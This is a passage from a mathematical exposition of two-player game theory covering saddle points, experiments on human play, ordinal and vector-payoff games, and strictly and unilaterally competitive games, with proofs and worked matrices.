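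The main argument for playing safe is that the guarantee doesn't depend on any belief about the opponent. It holds even against irrational opponents, although Colman says that the rule makes players choose as if they knew their opponent to be rational. The further claim that no other strategy would do better does need an assumption about the opponent. A player who gives up the guarantee also risks facing an opponent who has only pretended to be weak, or who will learn.

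In M, Player 1 wins 6 by playing R2 against C1 and 5 by playing R1. Suppose Player 1 believes that Player 2 will play C1 with probability q and C4 otherwise. Player 1's average payoff is then 2 + 3q from R1 and 1 + 5q from R2, so R2 is better only if q is above ½. If Player 2's other choice is C3 instead of C4, R2 is the best row only if q is above ¾.

Player 1 can also exploit a suspected mistake without risk. If Player 1 expects C1, choosing R1 wins 5 of the possible 6 and still guarantees 2. The only question is whether to pursue the remaining 1. Shifting a probability s, up to ½, from R1 to R2 raises the payoff against C1 by s and lowers the guarantee by s. This is worthwhile if the forecast is reliable, but otherwise Player 1 gives up s of its guaranteed payoff for an equal gain that may never come.

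### Do people play saddle points?

Early laboratory evidence suggests that people usually find a pure saddle point if they can see the payoff matrix and play the game many times. According to Colman, in the best-known experiment, Lieberman's *Human behavior in a strictly determined 3 × 3 matrix game* (1960), about half of the 30 students settled completely on their optimal strategy after 10 to 125 rounds, and 94 per cent played it consistently in the last 20. Some of those who still strayed late said they were bored. In Lieberman's earlier experiment with a 2×2 game, 10 of 14 students came to play the saddle point consistently over 200 rounds, and the other four came close.

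People make more errors when they meet each game only once. Robert Morin gave 28 students 28 different 2×3 games, and 140 of their 784 choices (18 per cent) were not optimal. They erred more often when the wrong strategy had the higher average payoff against an opponent choosing at random. In an experiment by Patrick Suppes and Richard Atkinson, 96 students had to infer the payoffs as they played, and their choices were still far from the saddle point after 200 rounds.

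Some departures from the saddle point are sensible. In 1964, Richard Brayer had 100 students play 90 different 3×3 games three times each. Against an opponent who always played optimally, they chose their saddle-point strategy an average of 2.75 times out of 3. Against an opponent who chose at random, they did so only 0.59 times out of 3. In these games another strategy earned more on average against random play, so the students were exploiting a weak opponent, as Colman recommends.

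Colman found a similar response in his own experiment. He had 84 people play 30 rounds of a 2×2 game with a saddle point, and they played their optimal strategy most often when their opponent also played optimally. They also played it more often when they saw a payoff matrix than when Colman presented the same game as a realistic conflict.

A later experiment gave players no chance to learn about their opponents. In *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Constant Sum Games*, 80 students in London each played ten 3×3 games once, with a different opponent each time and no feedback until the end. Every game had a single pure equilibrium, and the two players' payoffs added to £12. The students were paid for one game drawn at random. They chose their equilibrium strategy 80 per cent of the time and a strictly dominated strategy in 21 of 800 choices. Changing one cell of each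 matrix from £6 each to £7 and £5 made no clear difference. Rey-Biel (2009), in *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games*, reports a similar rate of 78 per cent for constant-sum games, compared with 70 per cent across all the games he studied.

The London students also estimated how many of their opponents would choose each strategy. On average, they expected 58 per cent to play the equilibrium strategy, but 80 per cent did. Players who gave up their guarantee because of such forecasts would have been counting on far more mistakes than their opponents made.

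## Saddle points when outcomes are only ranked

We scored chess as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, but we could also have used 100, 1 and 0. The saddle points in pure strategies are the same under any scoring that gives better results larger numbers.

### Comparisons within rows and columns

Let φ be a strictly increasing function, and replace every payoff K(x,y) by φ(K(x,y)). The saddle-point condition consists of inequalities between payoffs, and each inequality holds after the replacement exactly when it held before. The new game therefore has the same saddle points as the old one, and their payoff changes from v to φ(v).

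Saddle points remain under even larger changes, because the test for one compares an entry only with others in its own row and column. Shapley calls two matrices order equivalent if corresponding rows and columns have their entries in the same order. In M, the entries at (R1,C3) and (R3,C1) are both 3. If we change the first to 2.5 and the second to 3.5, every row and column keeps its order, so the four saddle points remain. No function φ could make this change, because it would have to map 3 to two different numbers. Biggar and Shames (2025) point out in *Preference graphs* that the same comparisons also determine which pure strategies dominate others.

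Mixed equilibria depend on more than the order of the outcomes. Take the matrix with rows (5, 3) and (3, 4) from Dresher's procedure, where Player 1's optimal probability p of playing the first row is 1/3 and the value is 11/3. If we replace the 5 with 9, the entries keep the same ranking, but Player 1's expected payoffs against the two columns become 3 + 6p and 4 − p. The optimal p then falls to 1/7, even though the first row now offers a larger payoff, and the value becomes 27/7.

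Games with only two possible results, such as a win and a loss, are an exception, because any increasing relabelling of two numbers amounts to multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant, which doesn't affect optimal mixed strategies.

### Which rankings fit an antagonistic game

Suppose we know only how Player 1 ranks the entries in each column and how Player 2 ranks the entries in each row. Biggar and Shames give a test for whether any antagonistic game fits these rankings. We reverse Player 2's rankings so that every comparison is between payoffs to Player 1. A fitting game exists exactly when no chain of comparisons implies that a payoff is larger than itself.

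Two people who want to meet fail this test. If neither would leave (Top, Left) or (Bottom, Right) without losing by it, the comparisons are

(Top, Left) > (Bottom, Left) > (Bottom, Right) > (Top, Right) > (Top, Left).

This is the chain that proved interchangeability, read backwards and with strict inequalities.

Lee (2009), in *The Testable Implications of Zero-sum Games*, starts from behaviour instead. Suppose we record every pair of strategies that two people choose in a table and in every smaller table made by removing rows or columns. Sprumont had already found conditions under which the recorded pairs are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of some game. Lee proves that, under those conditions, the game can be chosen to be antagonistic exactly when the pairs are also interchangeable in every table, so interchangeability is the only additional test for opposed interests in such records.

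The result applies only if each of the tables has a pure equilibrium, which rules out any game that contains matching pennies. Shapley's theorem on 2×2 submatrices gives a condition that guarantees pure equilibria in finite antagonistic games, though Lee knew of none.

### Shapley's generalized saddle points

A player who can only rank outcomes can't calculate an expected payoff, so mixed strategies don't help when the game has no saddle point. In 1953, Shapley proposed a solution that uses only pure strategies but replaces the single pair of strategies with a block of rows and columns.

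A set P of rows and a set Q of columns form a *generalized saddle point* if

- for every row outside P, some row in P has a larger entry in every column of Q, and
- for every column outside Q, some column in Q has a smaller entry in every row of P.

If each player expects the other to stay inside the block, neither has a reason to leave it. The whole matrix is always a generalized saddle point, because nothing lies outside it. A *strict saddle* is a generalized saddle point that contains no smaller one. If a strict saddle has only one entry, that entry is a strict saddle point in the usual sense.

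**Theorem (Shapley).** Every matrix has exactly one strict saddle.

*Proof.* A finite matrix has at least one, since we can keep shrinking the block until no smaller one works. Let P × Q and P′ × Q′ be two generalized saddle points. We show that their overlap is also one.

The two blocks overlap. The game restricted to P × Q has a mixed equilibrium (x,y). Against y, every row outside P gives Player 1 less than some row in P, and the same holds for Player 2's columns, so (x,y) is also an equilibrium of the full game. Every optimal strategy of Player 1 forms an equilibrium with y, so it uses only rows in P. By the same argument, it uses only rows in P′. The blocks therefore share a row, and likewise a column.

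Now take a row outside the overlap, say one that isn't in P. Some row in P beats it in every column of Q. If that row isn't in P′, some row in P′ beats it in every column of Q′, and so on, back and forth. In the shared columns, each row in this sequence beats the one before, so no row can appear twice. The sequence must end, and it can end only at a row in both P and P′. Columns work the same way, so the overlap is a generalized saddle point. Two different strict saddles would then contain a smaller one, which is impossible. ∎

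Harlan Mills suggested a way to find the strict saddle. We start from the smallest column maximum, which is always in the saddle. We then add any row that no other row beats in all the columns chosen so far, and any column that no other column beats in all the rows chosen so far. We repeat this until there is nothing left to add.

In M, we can start from the 2 at (R1,C2). All three rows tie in C2, so we add R2 and R3. Over these three rows, C2 beats C1, but no column beats C3 or C4, so we add both. The strict saddle of M has nine of the twelve entries, even though M has four ordinary saddle points. R2 stays in because neither R1 nor R3 beats it in C2.

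### Weak saddles can be swapped

Ties cause less trouble if we only require an inside row to be at least as large as the outside row in every column of Q, and an inside column to be at most as large as the outside column in every row of P. This weaker condition defines weak generalized saddle points, and those that contain no smaller one are called *weak saddles*. A weak saddle with one entry is the same as an ordinary saddle point, so M has four weak saddles.

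In 1964 there was still no general uniqueness result for weak saddles. Fifty years later, Brandt and colleagues proved that weak saddles, like saddle points, are equivalent and interchangeable.

**Theorem.** If P × Q and P′ × Q′ are weak saddles of an antagonistic game, then so are P × Q′ and P′ × Q. We can turn any of these blocks into any other by reordering its rows and columns.

Their example has no saddle point but four weak saddles:

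| | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R1** | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **R2** | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **R3** | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| **R4** | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **R5** | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The rows can be {R1,R3} or {R3,R4}, and the columns {C1,C3} or {C3,C5}. Every combination gives a block with one 3, one 2 and two 1s. For the block {R1,R3} × {C1,C3}, we compare rows only in columns C1 and C3. There, R1 with entries (2, 1) is at least as good as R2 with (2, 0) and R4 with (2, 1), and R3 with (1, 3) is at least as good as R5 with (1, 2). In rows R1 and R3, column C1 is at least as good for Player 2 as C2, C4 and C5. R4 can replace R1 because the two rows differ only in C2, which is outside all four blocks.

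*The main step of the proof.* Since P × Q is a weak saddle, every row of P′ has a row of P that covers it, meaning that it is at least as large in every column of Q. Suppose first that we can pair off the rows of P′ with the rows of P that cover them, with none left over, and that the same works for the other three comparisons between the two saddles. Write S(P,Q) for the sum of all entries in the block P × Q. Then

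S(P,Q) ≥ S(P′,Q) ≥ S(P′,Q′) ≥ S(P,Q′) ≥ S(P,Q).

This is the chain of inequalities for saddle points, with sums over blocks in place of single payoffs. The chain starts and ends with the same sum, so all the sums are equal, and each row or column equals the one that covers it. The four blocks therefore contain the same rows and columns in a different order. If one block covers an outside strategy, the swapped blocks cover it too, and a smaller weak generalized saddle point inside a swapped block would give a smaller one inside P × Q.

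In the remaining case, one saddle has an idle row or column, meaning one that covers nothing in the other saddle. Brandt and colleagues follow the covering rows back and forth between the two saddles, and do the same for the columns. The rows and columns that keep coming back form a smaller weak generalized saddle point inside the first saddle. But a saddle can't contain a smaller weak generalized saddle point, so this case can't occur.

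Every mixed equilibrium of a weak saddle is also an equilibrium of the full game. In the 5×5 example, the block with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3) has value 5/3, so the full game also has value 5/3. But a game can have equilibria outside its weak saddles. The game whose equilibria form a square has only one weak saddle, its pure saddle point, and the equilibrium at the opposite corner uses neither of the saddle point's strategies.

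If no two payoffs in a matrix are equal, the matrix has only one weak saddle, because two different blocks can't have the same entries. With ties, the number of weak saddles can grow exponentially with the size of the game. Brandt and colleagues left open how hard it is to compute even one.

The theorem depends on how we treat complete ties. Some definitions require the inside strategy to be strictly better at least once. Under such a definition, the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1) has two weak saddles, the left column and the bottom row. They have different shapes, and combining the row set of either one with the column set of the other does not give a weak saddle.

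### A unique solution that is not a rectangle

Biggar and Shames study another solution that needs only rankings. Suppose that one player at a time switches to any strategy that does better against the opponent's current one. A *sink equilibrium* is a set of entries from which such moves never lead out, and within which they can lead from any entry to any other. Every antagonistic game has exactly one, but it needn't be a rectangle:

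| | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R1** | −5 | 1 | 5 |
| **R2** | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| **R3** | 5 | 2 | −5 |

From the top left corner, Player 1 can raise the payoff down the left-hand column from −5 to −1 and then to 5. Player 2 can then lower it along the bottom row to 2 and −5, Player 1 can raise it along the right-hand column to −2 and 5, and Player 2 can lower it along the top row to 1 and back to −5. These moves visit all eight border entries. No improving move leads to the 0 in the middle, because it is the smallest entry in its column and the largest in its row. The sink equilibrium therefore contains the eight border entries but not the 0.

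### Outcomes that are only partly comparable

Some outcomes can't be ranked without further information. If one battle plan saves more ships and another saves more money, we may not know which a player prefers. Rozen's *Types of Equilibrium Points in Antagonistic Games with Ordered Outcomes* studies games with a partial order, in which some pairs of outcomes can be compared and others can't. In these games, whenever Player 1 prefers one outcome to another, Player 2 has the opposite preference.

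Write F(x,y) for the outcome. A saddle point (x\*, y\*) must satisfy

F(x,y\*) ≤ F(x\*,y\*) ≤ F(x\*,y)

for all x and y. A player who switches alone must therefore reach an outcome that is comparable with the present one and no better for that player.

Rozen identifies the saddle points by looking at each player's strategies separately. Player 1 can guarantee an outcome a if one of their strategies always leads to a or something higher in the order, and player 2 can guarantee a if one of theirs always leads to a or something lower. A strategy is *discriminating* if the opponent can guarantee each outcome it can lead to, so using it never gives the opponent more than they could have secured anyway.

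**Theorem (Rozen).** A pair (x\*, y\*) is a saddle point exactly when x\* and y\* are both discriminating.

*Proof.* Suppose (x\*, y\*) is a saddle point. Then F(x,y\*) ≤ F(x\*,y\*) ≤ F(x\*,y) for every x and y. By playing y\*, Player 2 can therefore guarantee any outcome F(x\*,y) that x\* can lead to. So x\* is discriminating. The argument for y\* is the same.

Now suppose both strategies are discriminating, and take any x and y. Player 1 has a strategy x′ that guarantees F(x,y\*), and Player 2 has a strategy y′ that guarantees F(x\*,y). If they use these two strategies against each other, then

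F(x,y\*) ≤ F(x′,y′) ≤ F(x\*,y).

Putting x = x\* gives one half of the saddle-point condition, and putting y = y\* gives the other. ∎

Whether x\* is discriminating doesn't depend on the strategy we pair it with. So if A is the set of Player 1's discriminating strategies and B is the set of Player 2's, the saddle points are exactly the pairs in A × B. They still form a rectangle, even though many outcomes may be incomparable.

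All saddle points also have the same outcome. The original chain of four inequalities proves this, because each step relates two comparable outcomes. In *Acceptable Points in Antagonistic Games with Ordered Outcomes*, Rozen reaches the same conclusion using the "centre" of a game, which consists of the outcomes that neither player can prevent the other from matching or improving on. If a saddle point exists, its outcome is the only one in the centre.

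### Three equilibria at the corners of a rectangle

A saddle point of this kind is hard to obtain when few outcomes are comparable. Rozen also considers a weaker condition, which he calls general equilibrium, under which no player can reach a *strictly better* outcome by changing strategy alone. Unlike a saddle point, a general equilibrium allows switches that lead to incomparable outcomes.

In the next game, every outcome has two parts. One outcome is higher than another if it is at least as large in both parts and larger in at least one. Player 1 prefers higher outcomes and Player 2 prefers lower ones.

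| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| **Bottom** | (2, −1) | (1, 0) |

At (Top, Left), Player 1 could switch to (2, −1), which is better in the first part and worse in the second. Player 2 could switch to (0, 0), which is higher in the first part and lower in the second. Neither switch is a clear improvement, so this is an equilibrium. At (Bottom, Left), both switches also lead to incomparable outcomes. At (Bottom, Right), Player 1 would do worse by switching to (0, 0), and Player 2 could reach only the incomparable outcome (2, −1). Both cells are also equilibria.

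At (Top, Right), however, Player 1 can switch from (0, 0) to (1, 0), which is strictly better. So (Top, Right) is not an equilibrium, even though it combines strategies from two equilibria, (Top, Left) and (Bottom, Right). The equilibria occupy exactly three corners of a rectangle, which saddle points cannot do. No two of their three outcomes are comparable.

The chain of comparisons fails because "not better than" isn't transitive. For example, (1, 0) is not better than (−1, 1), and (−1, 1) is not better than (0, 0), but (1, 0) is better than (0, 0).

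Rozen also defines an intermediate condition, *transitive equilibrium*. A pair of strategies meets it if no outcome that Player 1 can reach by switching or keeping strategies is strictly higher than any outcome that Player 2 can reach in the same way. If there are finitely or countably many outcomes, the transitive equilibria are exactly the pairs that become saddle points under some numbering of the outcomes that respects their order.

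All three equilibria in the example meet this condition too. If we number the outcomes (2, −1), (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0) as 1, 2, 3 and 4, (Top, Left) is a saddle point. If we number (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, −1) and (−1, 1) as 1, 2, 3 and 4, (Bottom, Right) is a saddle point. The saddle points for any single numbering form a rectangle, but saddle points collected from different numberings may not.

Not every general equilibrium is transitive. In Rozen's example, the current outcome is c, and Player 1 can switch to an outcome d and Player 2 to an outcome b. Neither d nor b is comparable with c, but d ranks above b. For c to be a saddle point, its number would have to be at least d's and at most b's, which is impossible because d's number is larger than b's.

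### Several payoffs at once

Games with vector payoffs are the main application of partial orders. Each pair of strategies leads to a list of numbers, such as amounts of different goods, and the players don't specify how much one good is worth relative to another. With mixed strategies, the players compare lists of expected payoffs entry by entry. Shapley introduced equilibria for such games, in which neither player can get a strictly better list by changing only their own strategy.

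He proved that we can find all of them by giving the parts positive weights and adding them up, but the two players may need different weights. In the last example, suppose Player 1 gives the two parts weights 1 and 2, while Player 2 gives them weights 2 and 1. At (Top, Left), Player 1's weighted gain is 1, and switching to Bottom would reduce it to 0. Player 2's weighted payment is −1, and switching to Right would raise it to 0, so neither player wants to switch. No common pair of weights makes this cell a saddle point, because Player 1 stays only if the second weight is at least one and a half times the first, and Player 2 stays only if it is no larger than the first.

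With these different weights, both players prefer (Top, Left) to (Top, Right), so their interests are opposed on each part but not on the outcome as a whole.

According to Hamel and Löhne (2017), in *A set optimization approach to zero-sum matrix games with multi-dimensional payoffs*, Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, believed that equilibria of games with vector payoffs were interchangeable. In 1985, Corley gave a counterexample in *Games with Vector Payoffs*:

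| | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|
| **R1** | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| **R2** | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

One equilibrium is (R1,C1). In another, Player 1 plays R1 with probability ¼ and Player 2 plays C1 with probability ¾. If Player 1 plays R1, as in the first equilibrium, and Player 2 plays the mixture from the second, the expected payoff is (¼, 1). Player 2 can lower it to (0, 1) by always playing C1, so the swapped pair isn't an equilibrium.

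Here one pair of weights works for both players at each equilibrium, but the two equilibria need different pairs. With weights 1 and 1, the payoff matrix has rows (1, 2) and (1, 1), and (R1,C1) is a saddle point. With weights 3 and 2, the rows are (2, 5) and (3, 2), and the optimal strategies play R1 with probability ¼ and C1 with probability ¾. The swap therefore combines optimal strategies from two different antagonistic games. The other swapped pair happens to be an equilibrium, so exactly three of the four combinations work again.

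Hamel and Löhne look for strategies with good guarantees instead. For each strategy of Player 1, they form the set of expected payoffs that Player 2 could bring about, and add all payoffs that are better for Player 1. They rule out a strategy if its set strictly contains another strategy's set, because the other strategy then protects Player 1 better. They compare Player 2's strategies the same way, with the directions reversed.

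In Corley's game, this leaves Player 1 with every strategy that gives R1 a positive probability, and Player 2 with every strategy that gives C1 a probability of at least ½. Always playing R1 guarantees Player 1 at least (0, 1), and playing each row with probability ½ guarantees at least (½, ½). Neither guarantee is better than the other, so no single list of payoffs can serve as the value of the game.

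The remaining strategies can be combined freely, because each player's set is defined without reference to the other's choice. But the swapped pair that failed to be an equilibrium consists of two such strategies, so two mixed strategies with good guarantees may not form an equilibrium, unlike in an ordinary matrix game. Hamel and Löhne prove that every matrix game with vector payoffs still has at least one pair of mixed strategies with good guarantees that does form an equilibrium.

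## Games whose players are not fully opposed

When players' interests are not exactly opposed, a game can have a single equilibrium payoff, interchangeable equilibrium strategies, both or neither. We describe such games with two payoff functions, u₁ for Player 1 and u₂ for Player 2. Each cell of the tables below shows Player 1's payoff first.

### Nash's solvable games

Nash called a game solvable if its equilibria are interchangeable. Two small examples in his 1951 paper show that interchangeability and a single payoff are separate properties.

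| Example 3 | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 1 | −10, −10 |
| **b** | −10, −10 | 1, 1 |

| Example 4 | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **b** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

In Example 3, each player gets 1 at both pure equilibria, (a,α) and (b,β). But if the players choose their strategies from different equilibria, each loses 10.

In Example 4, each player's payoff depends only on what the other does. Player 1 gets 1 if Player 2 plays α, and Player 2 gets 1 if Player 1 plays a. Neither player can gain by switching, so every pair of strategies is an equilibrium. Swapping strategies between equilibria therefore always gives another equilibrium, but the equilibrium payoffs range from 0 to 1.

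Example 3 also has a mixed equilibrium, in which both players toss a fair coin and average −4.5. So its equilibria share one payoff only if we leave out mixed strategies. In the next game they share one even with mixed strategies:

| | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **b** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A strategy pair is an equilibrium exactly when Player 1 plays a or Player 2 plays β, and every equilibrium gives both players a payoff of 1. But (a,α) and (b,β) are equilibria and (b,α) is not.

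If we draw the mixed strategy pairs as a square, the equilibria of this game are two adjacent edges. Each edge is what Nash calls a sub-solution, an interchangeable set of equilibria that we can't enlarge without losing interchangeability. Example 3 has three sub-solutions, each with a single equilibrium. A game is solvable when it has only one sub-solution.

Nash proved that every sub-solution is a product of closed convex sets, one for each player. For two players, suppose x and x′ are on Player 1's side of a sub-solution, and take any y on Player 2's side. Both x and x′ are best replies to y, so their average is too. Since y is a best reply to both, it is also a best reply to their average. The average therefore forms an equilibrium with every y on Player 2's side, and since the sub-solution can't be enlarged, it already contains these equilibria. In a solvable game the sides are also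 polytopes, as in a matrix game.

Nash also called a game *strongly solvable* if it is solvable and a player who leaves an equilibrium without changing their own payoff always arrives at another equilibrium. Example 4 is strongly solvable. M isn't, because Player 1 can move from (R1,C2) to (R2,C2) and still win 2, but (R2,C2) is not an equilibrium. Nash points out that an antagonistic game can be strongly solvable only if it has a saddle point in pure strategies. This condition is not sufficient, because M meets it without being strongly solvable.

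### A passive third player

With three players, a zero-sum game need not have a single value or interchangeable equilibrium strategies. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player who has only one strategy and receives −(u₁ + u₂). The equilibria stay the same because the third player has nothing to decide.

If we do this to Example 3, the third player loses 2 when the others coordinate and wins 20 when they don't, but the equilibria are still not interchangeable. If we do it to Example 4, the equilibria still have different payoffs. The two-player theory therefore depends on each player's gain being the other's loss, which a zero total ensures only when there are two players.

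### Strictly competitive games

A two-player game is strictly competitive if one player prefers one outcome to another exactly when the other player has the opposite preference. If this holds for pure strategies, replacing u₂ with −u₁ does not change how Player 2 ranks the outcomes. The pure equilibria are then the saddle points of u₁, so they are interchangeable and have the same payoffs.

Mixed equilibria can still behave differently. In the next game, Player 1 has the same payoffs as in the game whose equilibria form a square, but Player 2 now wins 3 when Player 1 loses 1.

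| | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R1** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **R2** | 0, 0 | 1, −1 | −1, 3 |
| **R3** | 0, 0 | −1, 3 | 1, −1 |

The players still rank the pure outcomes in opposite orders. As before, there is an equilibrium at (R1,C1) and another in which each player tosses a fair coin between their other two strategies. But Player 2 gets 0 in the first and an average of 1 in the second. The equilibrium strategies also can't be swapped, because if Player 1 tosses the coin and Player 2 plays C1, Player 2 gets 0 and could average 1 by moving to C2.

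To rule this out, we can require the players to have opposite preferences over mixed strategy pairs as well. Robert Aumann wrote in 1987 that the resulting games are zero-sum once we choose suitable payoff scales for the players, but he didn't prove it. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou gave two proofs in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*.

**Theorem.** If a finite two-player game is strictly competitive over mixed strategies, there are numbers λ > 0 and μ such that u₂ = −(λu₁ + μ) in every cell.

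To outline the proof, we write A for the matrix of Player 1's payoffs and B for the matrix of Player 2's losses. Strict competition means that A and B rank any two strategy pairs the same way, so their largest entries are in the same cells, and so are their smallest. If all entries of A are equal, the same is true of B and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, we rescale each matrix so that its smallest entry is 0 and its largest is 1.

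Suppose the rescaled matrices differ, and choose a cell where the difference B − A is largest in absolute value. Let t be the entry of A in that cell. Now let the players shift probability gradually from a cell where both matrices are 0 to a cell where both are 1. Player 1's expected payoff changes continuously from 0 to 1, so at some point it equals t. Player 1 is then indifferent between this mixture and the chosen cell, so Player 2 must be too. The average of B − A over the mixture therefore equals the largest difference. But the mixture gives positive probability to a cell where the difference is 0, so the average must be smaller in absolute value. This is a contradiction. ∎

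So these games differ from antagonistic games only in the unit and zero point of Player 2's payoffs. Even with mixed strategies, they still have one value and equilibrium strategies that can be swapped. *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (2024) extends this result.

The definition over pure strategies describes players who can only rank outcomes, and the theory of pure saddle points applies to them in full. Adler and colleagues say that this definition is "of no interest", which seems too harsh.

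### Almost strictly competitive games

In 1961, Aumann introduced a wider class of games by comparing two kinds of equilibrium. In an ordinary equilibrium, neither player can raise their own payoff by changing strategy alone. In a *twisted equilibrium*, neither player can lower the opponent's payoff by changing strategy alone. The two kinds of equilibrium are the same in an antagonistic game.

A game is almost strictly competitive if its ordinary and twisted equilibria have the same set of payoff pairs, and at least one strategy pair is both an ordinary and a twisted equilibrium. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) notes that each player has only one equilibrium payoff in such a game.

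To see why, let (x,y) be an ordinary equilibrium and (x′,y′) a twisted one. Then

u₁(x,y) ≥ u₁(x′,y) ≥ u₁(x′,y′).

The first inequality holds because Player 1 can't gain by leaving x, and the second because Player 2 can't hurt Player 1 by leaving y′. So every ordinary equilibrium gives Player 1 at least as much as every twisted equilibrium does, and the same argument works for Player 2. In an almost strictly competitive game, each ordinary equilibrium payoff is also a twisted one. Any two ordinary equilibrium payoffs for a player are therefore each at least as large as the other, so they are equal.

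The pairs that are equilibria of both kinds are interchangeable. They are the saddle points of u₁ that are also saddle points of −u₂. Each of these sets is a rectangle, and the overlap of two rectangles is a rectangle. But a game of this class can have other equilibria, and if the players use only pure strategies, swapping may fail for them:

| | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R1** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
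| **R2** | 0, 0 | −1, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **R3** | 0, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, −1 |

The ordinary equilibria are the five cells in the top row and the left column, all with payoffs of 0. The only twisted equilibrium is (R1,C1), which also has payoffs of 0, so the game is almost strictly competitive. If Player 1 plays R2 from the equilibrium (R2,C1) and Player 2 plays C2 from the equilibrium (R1,C2), both get −1, and either could do better by switching strategy.

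### Payoffs that depend only on the opponent

If we add an amount to Player 1's payoff that depends only on Player 2's choice, Player 1 can't influence it, so all of Player 1's best replies stay the same. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, call such additions non-strategic. A game is *zero-sum equivalent* if we can get it from a zero-sum game by adding non-strategic amounts. For two players this means

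u₁ = K(x,y) + c(y) and u₂ = −K(x,y) + d(x).

The equilibria are the saddle points of K, so they form a rectangle. If K has value v, an equilibrium (x,y) gives Player 1 a payoff of v + c(y) and Player 2 a payoff of −v + d(x). Payoffs may therefore differ between equilibria, but each player's equilibrium payoff depends only on which optimal strategy the other player uses. By switching between optimal strategies, a player can raise or lower the other's payoff without changing their own payoff. In Example 4, K is 0 everywhere, so each player's payoff depends only on the other's strategy.

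There is a simple test for such games. The sum of the two payoffs must split into a part that depends only on x and a part that depends only on y. If u₁ + u₂ = d(x) + c(y), we can take K = u₁ − c(y), and then u₂ is −K + d(x) as required. In a 2×2 table, the test is that adding up all the payoffs on one diagonal gives the same total as on the other. Another of Nash's examples, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, passes it:

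| Example 2 | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 1 | −10, 10 |
| **b** | 10, −10 | −1, −1 |

The total is 0 on both diagonals. If we set c(α) = 1 and c(β) = −1, K has rows (0, −9) and (9, 0). Its only saddle point is (b,β), which is also the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. Both players would be better off at (a,α). That common interest comes entirely from the amounts that each player gives the other, and neither player considers these amounts when choosing a strategy.

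Lahiri (2025), in *Two-Person Additively-Separable Sum Games*, studies the matrix games that pass this test. He writes the payoffs as aᵢⱼ + πᵢ for Player 1 and −aᵢⱼ + ρⱼ for Player 2, and proves that the mixed equilibria are exactly the solutions of the following linear program. Choose mixed strategies p and q and numbers α and β to maximize

Σᵢ πᵢpᵢ + Σⱼ ρⱼqⱼ − α − β,

where no row may pay Player 1 more than α against q, and no column may pay Player 2 more than β against p. The constraints never link p and β to q and α, so we can solve for each player separately. This is another way to see that the equilibria form a product. Player 1's half of the program maximizes the payoff that p guarantees in the antagonistic game with payoff K = aᵢⱼ + πᵢ − ρⱼ.

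Contests often have this form. Suppose two firms spend money to win a prize of fixed value, and each firm's chance of winning depends on both amounts. Their expected payoffs add up to the value of the prize minus what each firm spends, so the sum splits as required. Hwang and Rey-Bellet treat contests with any number of players as zero-sum equivalent games. They also prove that finite two-player games of this class typically have only one equilibrium.

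According to the same paper, every game can be written in exactly one way as the sum of a zero-sum equivalent game and a common-interest game in which each player's payoffs average 0 over their own strategies, whatever the others do. In Example 3, every payoff in the zero-sum equivalent part is −4.5, while in the common-interest part the players get 5.5 for coordinating and −5.5 for failing to. The first part gives neither player a reason to prefer one strategy to another, so all the difficulty of choosing comes from the second.

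Multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number doesn't change best replies either, so we can rescale each player's payoffs separately before applying the test. If the rescaled game passes, the original game's equilibria are interchangeable. Every game that is strictly competitive over mixed strategies passes after suitable rescaling.

### Unilaterally competitive games

The proof for saddle points compares only outcomes that differ in one player's strategy. It should therefore still work if the players' interests are opposed on those pairs of outcomes, even if they agree about some pairs that differ in both strategies. Kats and Thisse (1992) turned this condition into a definition that also works for more than two players in *Unilaterally competitive games*. A game is *unilaterally competitive* if a player who changes strategy alone gains exactly when every other player loses.

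The prisoner's dilemma in Example 2 meets this condition. A player who switches from a to b, or from α to β, gains, and the other player loses. The game isn't strictly competitive, because both players prefer (a,α) to (b,β). *Two Algorithms for Computing Exact and Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (2019) notes that two-player strictly competitive games are a subclass of unilaterally competitive games.

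Kats and Thisse also defined a weaker condition. In a *weakly* unilaterally competitive game, if a player gains by changing strategy, the others' payoffs may fall or stay the same, but they can't rise. If the change doesn't affect the player's own payoff, it can't affect the others' payoffs either.

*Optimal Strategies in n-Person Unilaterally Competitive Games* (De Wolf, 1999) gives an example in which three sellers can charge 89, 95 or 99 for the same product. The cheapest seller gets all the customers, and sellers who tie for cheapest share them. A price change that raises one seller's profit never raises another's, but it may leave the profit of a seller with no customers unchanged. In equilibrium all three charge 89 and earn about 29.7 each.

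For two players, the weak condition already gives both properties. Let (x\*,y\*) be an equilibrium. Player 2 can't gain by switching to some y, so by the weak condition Player 1 can't lose from the switch, which means u₁(x\*,y) ≥ u₁(x\*,y\*). Player 1 can't gain by leaving x\* either, so (x\*,y\*) is a saddle point of u₁. By the same argument, it is a saddle point of −u₂. The equilibria are exactly the pairs that are saddle points of both functions. They all have the same payoffs, and they form a rectangle because they are the intersection of two rectangles, one for each function.

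The weak condition does lose another feature of antagonistic games, that every strategy with the best guarantee belongs to an equilibrium. De Wolf shows this with a 2×2 game:

| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| **u** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
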